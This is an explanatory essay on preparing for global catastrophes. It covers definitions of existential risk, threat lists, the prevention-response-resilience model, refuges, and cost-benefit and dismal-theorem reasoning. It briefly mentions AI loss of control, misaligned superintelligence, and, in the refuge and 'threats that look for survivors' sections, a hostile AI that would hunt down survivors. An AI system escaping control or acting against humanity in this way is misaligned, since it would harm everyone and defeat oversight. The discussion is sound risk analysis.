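# Preparing for global catastrophes, and what a call to "be prepared" for an unnamed threat can achieve

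## Which catastrophes are meant, and what it is to be prepared

Global catastrophe preparedness means getting ready for events that would harm people in most of the world at once, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or the impact of a large asteroid. Governments write plans and stockpile supplies for some of these events, philanthropic donors fund research on them, and a number of AI researchers and company heads have warned that AI could also cause a catastrophe on this scale. Many of the appeals that come out of this work are general calls for the world to be ready that don't specify the event, or don't specify what a reader should do about it. What such an appeal can achieve is an open question, and depends a good deal on which preparations exist and whether people act when asked.

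### How large a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms people across the world, up to the collapse of civilisation. A US law of December 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, similarly defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) used almost identical words when they assessed these risks at the research organisation RAND, after Congress had called for an assessment. Other researchers prefer a number but disagree on it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets the threshold at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and counts everyone affected,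 including survivors.

An extinction-level threat is one that could kill every human being, though it may do far less harm. For example, a virus able to kill everyone might die out in the first city it reaches.

Existential risk is the term most likely to confuse, because lawyers and philosophers use it differently. In the American law it means only the potential for human extinction. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, also counted threats of "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for a desirable future, so a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds is an existential catastrophe in his sense, even if millions of people survive. He specified *premature* extinction because, as Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, and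 the catastrophe is that it happens early. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes similar distinctions for AI, separating extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but never regain meaningful influence. Researchers usually use the term in the wider sense, to mean a risk of extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

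These events differ greatly in scale. Staffordshire Prepared's *How to prepare for a power cut*, a page of advice for residents of an English county, describes a large power cut that in a very serious case lasts a few days. Heating, lighting and phones fail, and water supplies and cash machines may fail too. Nearly everyone lives through three days of this, and engineers from elsewhere repair the grid. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would kill roughly 80 million of the world's eight billion or so people, in every country at about the same time. That would be a global catastrophe on any of the definitions above (assuming that at least one person in ten fell ill), but unlike extinction, it would leave 99 people in a hundred alive to run the farms and hospitals.

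A war that kills all of humanity would kill about 80 million more people than a war that kills 99%. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because extinction would also prevent all the history that might have followed. Bostrom estimated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, some 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live. This number is a measure of the loss only for someone who values a possible future life as much as a present one, which Bostrom assumed to keep the case simple. A reader who rejects the assumption would still count eight billion deaths, but has less reason to treat the last 80 million as worse than the rest.

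### The threats usually named

Congress wrote a list of examples into the 2022 law, and researchers' lists tend to look much like it:

- Nuclear war would kill through blast, fire and radiation, and smoke from burning cities could dim the sunlight and cut harvests for years.
- A severe pandemic, from a natural pathogen or an engineered one, could reach every country before anyone had a vaccine.
- An asteroid or comet several kilometres wide would devastate the region it struck and could throw up enough dust and soot to darken the rest of the world.
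- A supervolcano can eject more than a thousand cubic kilometres of material in one eruption, enough to cool the climate for years.
- Abrupt climate change would shift temperatures or rainfall faster than farmers could adapt.
- AI could help people to build weapons, or could end in loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and control is very costly or impossible to regain.

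Congress wrote of "emerging technologies", a broad phrase that includes AI without naming it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) instead groups the dangers by origin. It lists supervolcanoes as natural, nuclear conflict as human-made, and misaligned superintelligence (a vastly capable AI system whose goals conflict with human ones) as emerging.

None of the six has to end in extinction, and for most of them a smaller disaster is much more likely. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which sorts loss-of-control events by severity, raises the possibility that there are few ways to reach an extinction-level outcome. So a person who prepares for "nuclear war" or "a pandemic" is preparing for a range of events, and what helps at one end may be useless at the other.

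### Preparedness, prevention, response, resilience

Preparedness consists of the plans, stocks, skills and authority that people put in place before an event so that they can act when it comes. *Preparedness* (2017), a glossary entry by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), lists the usual components: contingency planning, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination, evacuation and public information, and training and field exercises. According to the entry, all of these need legal and budgetary support. Stockpiled medicine, for example, does little good if no official has the authority to release it.

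Preparedness is what people must do in advance for prevention, response and resilience to work. Prevention stops an event from starting, response stops it from spreading, and resilience is the ability to survive it once it has spread. In a town, for example, fire codes prevent some fires by restricting which materials and wiring builders can use. The fire brigade responds when a house burns anyway, and insurance and rebuilding give the town its resilience. To be prepared, the council has to train the crew and lay the hydrants, and householders have to buy insurance, before a fire starts.

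The UN's terms are close to these but somewhat looser. UNDRR's *Prevention* includes dams and earthquake-proof buildings, which prevent the harm but not the flood or earthquake itself. UNDRR's *Response* covers what people do just before, during and immediately after a disaster, and describes how well they do it as dependent on earlier preparation. UNDRR's *Resilience* defines resilience as everything from resisting a hazard to recovering from it.

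The comparison with fire fails at the largest scale. A town with a burning warehouse can call the fire brigade from the next town, and an insurer can pay for one house because thousands of other customers' houses did not burn that year. In a global catastrophe, there may be nobody unaffected to send help or cover the losses. Nobody can rebuild after an extinction either, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes from this that existential risks demand prevention rather than reaction. That is right about extinction itself, but reacting may still work before that point. A pathogen that could kill everyone has to spread first, and while it spreads, doctors may still contain it and a group of people in isolation may still outlast it.

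Preparations also differ in how many threats they serve. In all-hazards planning, people build capacities that are useful in many kinds of emergency, instead of writing one plan for each threat. UNDRR's entry on preparedness covers both approaches, including capacities to manage "all types of emergencies" and plans for "specific potential hazardous events". Congress took the all-hazards approach in part of the 2022 law. The U.S. Code requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs (food, water, shelter, communications, sanitation and health services, public safety) after a catastrophic incident of any origin, natural or man-made. A British minister similarly recommended household emergency plans "regardless of the cause of the emergency" in a Commons debate that Westminster Brief reproduces.

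Stored water helps after a flood, a cyber attack or a burst main, but it can't stop an asteroid. That requires something more specialised, such as a spacecraft that can push the asteroid off course, which wouldn't help with other threats.

### What a call to prepare can leave open

A general call is a public appeal to prepare that leaves open at least one of four things: what the threat is, when it may come, who should act, and what they should do. Appeals differ in which of these they leave open. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) introduced the British government's Be Ready campaign, which asks households to keep three days of supplies but does not tie the request to a particular emergency or date. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), named extinction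 from AI as the threat but specified no date, no actor and no action beyond making it a global priority.

Someone calling for preparation can leave the threat unnamed when one action serves against many threats. A household can store water, for example, without knowing whether a storm or a hacker will cut the supply. Leaving the date open is more expensive, because stocks expire and crews need retraining for as long as the wait lasts. Someone who cannot give a date can sometimes give a trigger instead, by making a conditional commitment, which is a promise to take a stated action if events cross a stated threshold.

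An appeal that doesn't say who should act lets each reader assume that the duty falls on someone else. And if it doesn't specify what to do, nobody can check afterwards whether anyone complied. That may be acceptable if the appeal is meant only to put a subject on the agenda, but someone must later specify who should do what.

### Learning about events that have never happened

Forecasters can survey people after a storm to find out how they responded to a warning, but human extinction would leave no one to survey. Storm Éowyn struck the UK in January 2025, and surveys by the Met Office, the national weather service, suggest that 99% of people in the red warning area knew of the warning and that 95% of those took some action. People were reporting their own behaviour, so the figures may be too high, but forecasters can still use the answers to write a better warning next time.

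Bostrom reasoned that humanity has survived natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. If natural events had carried a 1% risk of extinction in every century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99<sup>2000</sup>, or about two in a billion. The argument is weakened by the fact that only a species that survived can look back over its record, so independent evidence, such as how often large asteroids strike, also matters. The argument also doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI, because humans have lived with these for a lifetime at most.

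For the newer threats, people fall back on judgement. Bostrom reported that those who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and he conceded that such estimates "rely heavily on subjective judgment". Calculation helps less than one might hope, because the calculation may itself be wrong. Suppose scientists work out that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that their analysis has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the real chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the figure they calculated. (The numbers are invented. The structure of the argument is Bostrom's, who took it from earlier work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg.)

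Success is hard to observe too. If governments spend money to prevent a nuclear war and none happens, the spending may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. Near misses help a little. The Center for AI Safety's overview of AI risks describes one from 1962, when US forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba. The captain wanted to reply with a nuclear torpedo, but another commander, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. This can be taken as proof that war came very close or that a second officer's veto was a safeguard that worked, and a single episode isn't enough to settle which.

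Smaller disasters are the obvious substitute for experience of a global catastrophe, but their lessons may not scale up. Bostrom pointed out that the Spanish flu, the Holocaust and both world wars scarcely register on a graph of world population over the past century, so even that century's worst events rank near the bottom of the scale of global catastrophes. Larger disasters can also pose a different kind of problem. A grain reserve that carries a country through one bad harvest may be empty by the third in a row, and managing the reserve better won't help after that.

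Partial evidence is still available. Theorists can work out which measures would help against many threats. Where modelling is possible, Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), researchers should try to quantify unlikely catastrophes instead of studying only the likelier and milder outcomes. Written plans and spending records show what governments and donors intended and what they paid for. Engineers can run physical tests on asteroid deflection, on resilient food (food that people can produce when sunlight, trade or industry fails) and on refuges, where a group could survive and later rebuild. Officials can hold tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an invented emergency to find the gaps in their plans. Psychologists can run experiments on warnings, and pollsters can ask people what supplies they have at home. Real emergencies test preparations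 that people made for a different or smaller threat. Each kind of evidence covers only part of what a successful response would require. Engineers can establish that a spacecraft moves an asteroid, for example, without knowing whether governments would agree in time to launch it.

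## Theory: what can be prepared without knowing the threat

To kill everyone, a catastrophe has to start, grow until it is global, and then reach the last group of survivors. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) builds a simple model on this sequence, which helps show what people can do without knowing which threat is coming.

### How the chances combine

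They write the probability that a given threat causes extinction within some period, say by 2100, as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. Prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g* and resilience lowers *e*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineered virus has a 10% chance of causing a serious outbreak this century, that such an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and that such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Stricter laboratories might halve the chance of an outbreak to 5%, which would lower the chance of extinction to one in two thousand. Because the three chances are multiplied, faster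 detection would have the same effect if it halved the chance of an outbreak becoming a global catastrophe to 10%, and so would shelters if they halved the chance of a catastrophe killing everyone to 2.5%.

Equal cuts in percentage points don't have equal effects. Cutting the chance of an outbreak from 10% to 8% lowers the risk of extinction by a fifth, while cutting the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone from 5% to 3% lowers it by two fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three chances they can halve the most times with the resources they have. A chance close to 100% is usually a poor candidate. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage is global almost at once and no one could contain it at an early stage, so money for reducing asteroid risk should go to deflecting asteroids and to keeping people fed after an impact.

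For many other threats, people could improve prevention, response and resilience alike. The easiest improvements to any one of them soon run out, and it then costs less to halve the risk again by improving another. So a large enough budget should cover all three, though a small one may be spent before it makes sense to spread it.

The equation is true by definition, but the halving rule assumes that a measure aimed at one chance doesn't change the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how this can fail when a measure mainly prevents catastrophes from which people would have recovered anyway. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that there is a 10% chance of a mild catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and a 1% chance of a severe one, which has a 50% chance of doing so. The total risk of extinction is about 0.6%. Preventing every mild catastrophe would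 remove about ten elevenths of the chance that a catastrophe starts, but it would lower the risk of extinction only to 0.5%. Measures can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions in a pandemic, which might slow research on a treatment.

### When nobody can name the threat

Prevention usually depends on knowing the cause. Astronomers can search for asteroids and inspectors can visit laboratories, but someone who hears only that a catastrophe may come doesn't know what to look for. Barth and Schreft (2025) make a similar argument about financial crises in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*. They reserve the term "black swan" for events that nobody could have known about beforehand. They conclude that nobody can prevent a new one, so policymakers should make the financial system resilient to crises they can't foresee.

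Some prevention is still possible. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss dangers that people create without realising it, whether they are a small group working on a new technology or a whole population. For example, builders used asbestos widely before anyone understood that it caused disease, though the harm was far below the scale of extinction. Institutions can make such mistakes less likely by scanning for new dangers, adopting cautious rules for unfamiliar work and making sure that warnings reach someone who can act. These are jobs for laboratories, companies and governments, and a household that hears a general call to be prepared can do little about them.

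Preparing a response depends less on knowing the threat. A government can keep trained teams on standby so that they can act soon after a threat is detected, and it can write plans that the disaster itself won't disable, such as a printed plan for a power cut. People can sometimes respond before they understand the threat. Baum (2015), in *Risk and Resilience For Unknown, Unquantifiable, Systemic, and Unlikely/Catastrophic Threats*, cites the Venetians, who quarantined incoming ships against the plague centuries before anyone identified the bacterium that causes it.

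Baum argues that threats are rarely completely unknown, and that the limited information people have is usually enough both to analyse the risk and to build resilience. Baum therefore disputes the idea that unknown threats call for resilience alone. This seems right for most general calls to be prepared. Someone who makes such a call probably has in mind a list of threats much like the one Congress wrote, and is unsure mainly about which of them will happen.

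Planners with a list of threats can choose between measures that help against all of them and measures that help against only one. Suppose that ten threats each carry a one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction, for a total of about one in a thousand. A programme that halves the risk from one of them lowers the total by 5%. A food reserve that cuts the risk from each of them by a tenth lowers the total by 10%, but if the reserve works against only four of the ten, it lowers the total by 4%. Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* starts from the complaint that governments often plan for one catastrophe at a time and so miss measures that would help with several. How much they miss depends on how many threats each measure works against.

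### The argument from engineering

In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) looked to engineering for measures that would work against a catastrophe of unknown cause. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in ways they haven't foreseen, and they give up some performance to make those failures rarer or less harmful. One way is to leave a margin, which they call a safety factor. An engineer who calculates that a bridge can bear 100 tons may set the limit at 50 tons, or even 10. The margin protects against a hidden crack, a mistake in the calculation or an unusually heavy lorry, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which will occur.

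In Jebari's view, humanity already has a margin of this kind because people are numerous and live on most of the planet's land. He counts diversity as another such margin. Farmers who all keep the same fast-growing breed produce meat more cheaply, but one unknown pathogen could kill a large share of their animals. He warns against choosing diversity with one threat in mind, since people who varied only in their immune systems might do well in a pandemic but badly in any other catastrophe.

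Engineers also build safety barriers, each meant to prevent the disaster by itself. A medieval fortress had a moat, high walls and soldiers with boiling oil, and some had a secret way out for the nobility. The barriers have to be independent and as different as possible, so that whatever gets past one doesn't automatically get past the next. For humanity as a whole, Jebari recommends underground refuges and food stores in many separate places.

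Independence between barriers is the hardest part of this to achieve. If a town's cold store, water pumps and hospital all run on the same grid, one long power cut disables all three, so they are not independent barriers. A planner who can't name the threat can still trace what each barrier depends on. Tracing these dependencies is perhaps the most practical lesson from Jebari's argument, and it costs much less than a refuge.

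### What each threat would take away

Threats with different origins can do the same damage. An asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could all darken the sky, so food stored for one would also be useful in the others. Sorting threats by what they would destroy therefore helps show how widely a measure applies. The sorting is rough, because the damage depends as much on the size of an event as on its kind.

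| Threat | Sunlight for crops | Electricity and trade | Safe human contact | Ability to hide from an enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes, if enough smoke rises | Yes | No | Not usually |
| Large asteroid or comet | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Supervolcano | Yes, in part | In part | No | No |
| Severe pandemic | No | Yes, if too many workers are ill or stay at home | Yes | No |
| Abrupt climate change | No, though harvests may fail | In part | No | No |
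| Hostile AI, or people trying to kill everyone | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| General measures that help | Stored food, resilient food | Local stocks, hand tools, printed manuals, power from outside the grid | Protective equipment, quarantine, refuges that people already occupy | Secrecy and distance, at best |

Of these, the loss of sunlight could have the largest immediate effect on food. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models how civilisations collapse and recover, cites research in which the climate disruption after a nuclear war causes a famine affecting more than five billion people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two ways a nuclear war could cause extinction. Cold and hunger could kill everyone, or the survivors could fail to rebuild and die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

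Losing electricity and trade is dangerous because modern production depends on many specialised systems at once. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson lists electricity, water, food, transport, communications and sewage among these systems, and argues that a long failure in any one could cause the others to fail. People also have less reason to cooperate when they don't expect to live long. A judge who has never considered taking a bribe might take one to stay alive. Others would then expect to get away with theft, and soon nobody would invest in anything a thief could carry off.

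Stored food helps with three of the four losses, since people need it when crops fail, when deliveries stop, or when they have to stay away from each other. It is therefore the best candidate for something useful a caller could request without naming the threat. The amount needed still depends on the threat. Three days of tins would get a household through a power cut, but a dark sky could last for years, and people would then need to produce resilient food as well as store it. Field tests are needed to find out whether they could produce enough.

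Some threats don't fit any category. A gamma-ray burst, an intense blast of radiation from a distant star, could make the whole planet deadly, and people would have to live off Earth to be safe from it.

### The case for refuges

Hanson's case for building a refuge is based on how the severity of disasters varies. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of an event more severe than *s* is roughly proportional to *s*<sup>−α</sup>, a pattern called a power law. The smaller α is, the more slowly the chance falls as severity increases. For deaths in terrorist attacks, α is about 1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. For deaths in wars, α is about 0.41, so a war ten times as deadly is only about two and a half times as rare. If this pattern holds for even the largest wars, they account for most of the expected deaths from war.

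No data exist for events that kill nearly everyone, so Hanson had to guess how the curve ends. In one version, people hardly differ in their ability to survive, so an event strong enough to kill almost everyone kills everyone. The chance of that is about one in a thousand each year, or nearly 10% in a century. In the other, people differ a great deal, because some are healthier, richer, better armed or further from the event. The annual chance that nobody survives is then below one in three million, and the chance that fewer than a hundred people survive is about one in five hundred thousand.

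Hanson assumed that humanity needs a hundred survivors living near each other, because groups of about seventy people seem to have settled Polynesia and the Americas. On that assumption, a refuge determines whether humanity survives when an event would otherwise leave some people alive but fewer than a hundred. Subtracting one of Hanson's figures from the other puts the chance of such an event at roughly one in six hundred thousand each year. In the version where people hardly differ, the number of survivors has almost no chance of falling near a hundred, and Hanson saw little point in preparing for that case. The refuge is therefore most useful in the version where people differ more, although extinction is already hundreds of times less likely there. Hanson presented the numbers as an illustration, but this relationship doesn't depend on their exact size.

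Jebari reached the same recommendation without using a curve, and described the refuge in more detail. About 150 people would live underground, far from cities, with a small nuclear reactor and the means to grow food for decades. The refuge would always be occupied, because people who fled there at the last minute could bring in a virus with a long incubation period. The state would choose residents by lot, like jurors, and they would spend some weeks in quarantine and stay for a year or so. Jebari thought the refuge would cost a fraction of what a Moon colony would and use existing technology.

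Jebari and Hanson disagree about what to put in a refuge. Jebari wanted solar panels, manufacturing equipment and scientific records, partly because earlier generations have already used up the coal and oil that are easy to reach. Hanson thought that a hundred people could not support an industrial society whatever supplies they had, and suggested filling the refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. He expected humanity to return to its present numbers within twenty thousand years and didn't think that used-up resources would change the pace much. The disagreement matters to planners because people in a refuge stocked for the wrong kind of recovery might survive the catastrophe but die after they leave.

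### How often would a refuge decide the outcome?

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) described a refuge as useful only if a global catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they then help civilisation recover when the people outside could not have managed it without them. He examined about sixteen proposed catastrophes to see how many would meet the last two conditions if they happened.

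Several catastrophes would kill the people in the refuge too, including an attack by a hostile AI. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave far too many people alive elsewhere for a refuge to matter. Rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake that threatens humanity, which is also an objection to Hanson's use of the power law. The Chilean earthquake of 1960 was close to the limit. Climate change and nearby exploding stars could damage the environment for so long that people leaving the refuge would face the same problem as everyone else.

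Beckstead found only two scenarios in which people in a refuge might be the sole survivors of the destruction itself, and he doubted both. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactive material. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and it would be hard to spread the material evenly enough to kill everyone. The other is a pandemic engineered to kill all humans. It would have to reach more than a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, as well as submarine crews of over a hundred who can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Beckstead didn't rule this out, since an attacker could spray remote areas from the air or use a disease that animals carry.

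Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear wars threaten people mainly through hunger, and a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the grain, livestock and fish that remained outside. Beckstead thought a refuge might still help in a famine or a social collapse, because it would keep people with food, tools and the right skills together, whereas the survivors of a terrible pandemic might be too scattered to organise anything. He also considered that isolated peoples might survive but never rebuild an industrial society. Even in these cases, farmers, survivalists and armed groups who had seized a grain store could do much of what a refuge would do.

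Very few of the scenarios people have thought of seem to leave the right number of survivors for a refuge to matter. Jebari would reply that the refuge is for catastrophes nobody has foreseen. Beckstead answered that those would probably resemble the known ones, and would mostly do too much or too little damage for a refuge to help. That is a reasonable default, but the known scenarios are the ones that were easiest to imagine, and they may not be typical.

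A better reason to keep the question open is that catastrophes may not be independent. Beckstead left out combinations of them because two independent disasters are very unlikely to coincide. But a first catastrophe can weaken the defences against a second, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out. If a war had already reduced a population to scattered groups, it would take less to reach the point where a hundred well-supplied people would matter.

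Even a refuge that works has to do better than the alternatives. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) proposes a test for space settlements that applies equally well to bunkers. It compares the chance that a settlement would save humanity from an event that would otherwise kill everyone with the share of such events that the same effort would avert through prevention or resilience on Earth. A settlement that would succeed in 5% of cases is no better insurance than a cheaper programme that averts 10% of them. Beckstead guessed that biosecurity, nuclear security, wider survival skills and ways to expand food production quickly would all do more than refuges. The last two, like refuges, are general measures, so his doubts about bunkers do not weaken most of the case for resilience.

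### Threats that look for survivors

Anyone who relies on food stores, hand tools and remote shelters is assuming that the threat won't react to these preparations. A volcanic eruption doesn't target food stores, and a virus reaches a remote island only if something carries it there. But an enemy, human or machine, that wants nobody to survive can study the plans, attack the shelters first, or wait for people to leave them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put such enemies in a separate class for this reason.

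Secrecy is the obvious defence, and Jebari wanted the location of his refuge to be a state secret. But secrecy fits badly with a public call to prepare, since a government can't ask millions of people to build shelters without the enemy hearing of it. Dispersal may work better against a weak enemy. A terrorist group that releases a virus may be unable to search for the people it missed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore thought that permanently occupied refuges might help somewhat even here, whereas Beckstead expected that a powerful hostile force would easily destroy any survivors. They may have had enemies of different strength in mind, and people disagree about how strong a hostile AI would be. Against an enemy that can find everyone, *e* stays close to 1 whatever people have stored, and the chance of extinction is roughly *c* × *g*. People can then lower that chance only by stopping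 the enemy before the catastrophe is global, and for that they need some idea of who or what the enemy is.

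## Theory: how much to spend when the probability is unknown

A planner who has chosen a general measure, such as a food reserve, still has to decide how large to make it. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis for questions like this. Officials put a money value on what a measure would achieve and fund it if that value exceeds the cost. For measures that save lives, they use a figure called the value of a statistical life.

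Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

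Now suppose that a programme lowers the chance that everyone in a country of 330 million people dies by one in a million. The most it would be worth spending on the programme is

330,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × $10 million = $3.3 billion

The programme saves 330 lives on average, though in practice it almost certainly saves either nobody or everybody. That average assumes the programme reduces the chance that everyone dies by one in a million, and nobody knows how to measure a change that small. If the real change were one in a hundred million, the programme would be worth only $33 million.

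### The case from present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley consider much larger risks in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They count only events that would kill at least five billion people, and they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent and constant over time, the chance of at least one such event is about 17% in a century and 1.85% in a decade. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

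Shulman and Thornley list measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years, because later benefits count for less, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

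The 0.1 points is the weakest number here. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a judgement about measures nobody has tried on this scale. On their cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if it achieved only half the assumed effect. Using the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, it would still pass with about a quarter of the effect.

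They also have an argument that doesn't depend on unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so it would be worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century, so this would remove a fifth of the risk. The pandemic measures on their list would cost less than $32 billion a year. This argument is more convincing than the larger calculation, but it supports only the spending on pandemics.

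Refuges fail the test because they would save few of the people now alive. Someone who values all possible future generations would still want refuges, but Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on that view would have to impose burdens that voters would reject. They suggest asking people what they would willingly give. If Americans would each pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

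### When the expected loss has no limit

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each loss by its probability and adds up the results, but the sum can fail to settle on a number. In Hanson's figures for terrorist attacks, each tenfold increase in deaths adds less to the expected total than the one before. For wars, the probability falls so slowly that each increase adds about four times as much as the last, and the total keeps growing until the death toll reaches the whole population. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme events falls this slowly. Some fat-tailed distributions, but not all, have an infinite expected loss.

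Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that people can arrive at a fat tail simply because they have limited data. In the simplest version of his model there are two periods, now and about two centuries from now. Consumption now is 1 and future consumption is *C* = *e*<sup>*Y*</sup>, where *Y* is uncertain and is very negative if climate change is disastrous. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and Weitzman set its worth at *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone with half as much values an extra unit four times as highly. The amount people should give up now to provide one certain extra unit in the future is then

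*M* = β × E[*C*<sup>−η</sup>] = β × E[*e*<sup>−η*Y*</sup>]

where E means the average over all possible outcomes and β is a discount for delay. If *Y* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, *M* is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and it may be larger than they think. Allowing for this gives *Y* a fatter tail, in which the probability of a disaster shrinks only as a power of its size. The factor *e*<sup>−η*Y*</sup> grows exponentially as *Y* falls, which is faster than the probability shrinks, so *M* is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes *M* finite.

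Nobody can lose more than everything, so Weitzman put a floor under consumption and based its level on how much society would pay to avoid its own end. If that amount is a hundred times a person's consumption and η is 2, the floor is 1% of present consumption. If it is a thousand times, the floor is 0.1%, and an extra unit of consumption in the worst case is worth a hundred times as much as at the 1% floor. His "dismal theorem" is that *M* grows without limit as the value placed on avoiding society's end grows. *M* is finite for any given value, but it may depend mostly on that value, which nobody knows how to choose.

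In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distribution, but that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, which summarises a later version of the reply, reports that Nordhaus thought the right level of spending also depends on whether society can use new knowledge to prevent the event. People who learn early that the climate is warming unusually fast can change course, but Weitzman's two-period model leaves out most of this gradual learning.

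*Testing the dismal theorem* reports a test of whether estimates of the damage from carbon emissions have tails fat enough to make the average infinite. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third did at low discount rates, and a collection of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support. This suggests that Nordhaus was right that the theorem applies only narrowly. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. One of the ideas that survives is that planners shouldn't drop the worst outcomes from a calculation merely because their probabilities are hard to estimate. But the theorem can't set a budget, because an infinite expected loss would justify spending any sum on any measure that reduced it, and planners would have no way to choose between two such measures.

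### Why the amounts cannot be added

Even with reliable probabilities, planners can go wrong by looking at catastrophes one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve future consumption unless people avert it. Well-being is minus the sum of 1/*C* over the present and the future, where *C* is consumption, which corresponds to η = 2. If only one catastrophe existed, people would give up at most 33% of their consumption, now and later, to avert it. If the other were also coming, they would give up as much as 40% to avert the first, because a further loss would hurt more when they were already poorer. But they would give up at most 60% to avert both, less than the 80% that planners would get by adding the two separate figures.

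Now suppose that averting each one costs 35% of consumption. Taken alone, each is worth averting, since 40% is more than 35%. The results are as follows:

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to avert one and accept the other. After people have paid for the first, a second payment hurts them more. In general, if *B* is the proportional gain in well-being from averting a catastrophe and *K* is the proportional loss from paying for it, the best set of catastrophes to avert is the one that maximises

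(1 + *B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub> + …) / [(1 + *K*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *K*<sub>2</sub>)…]

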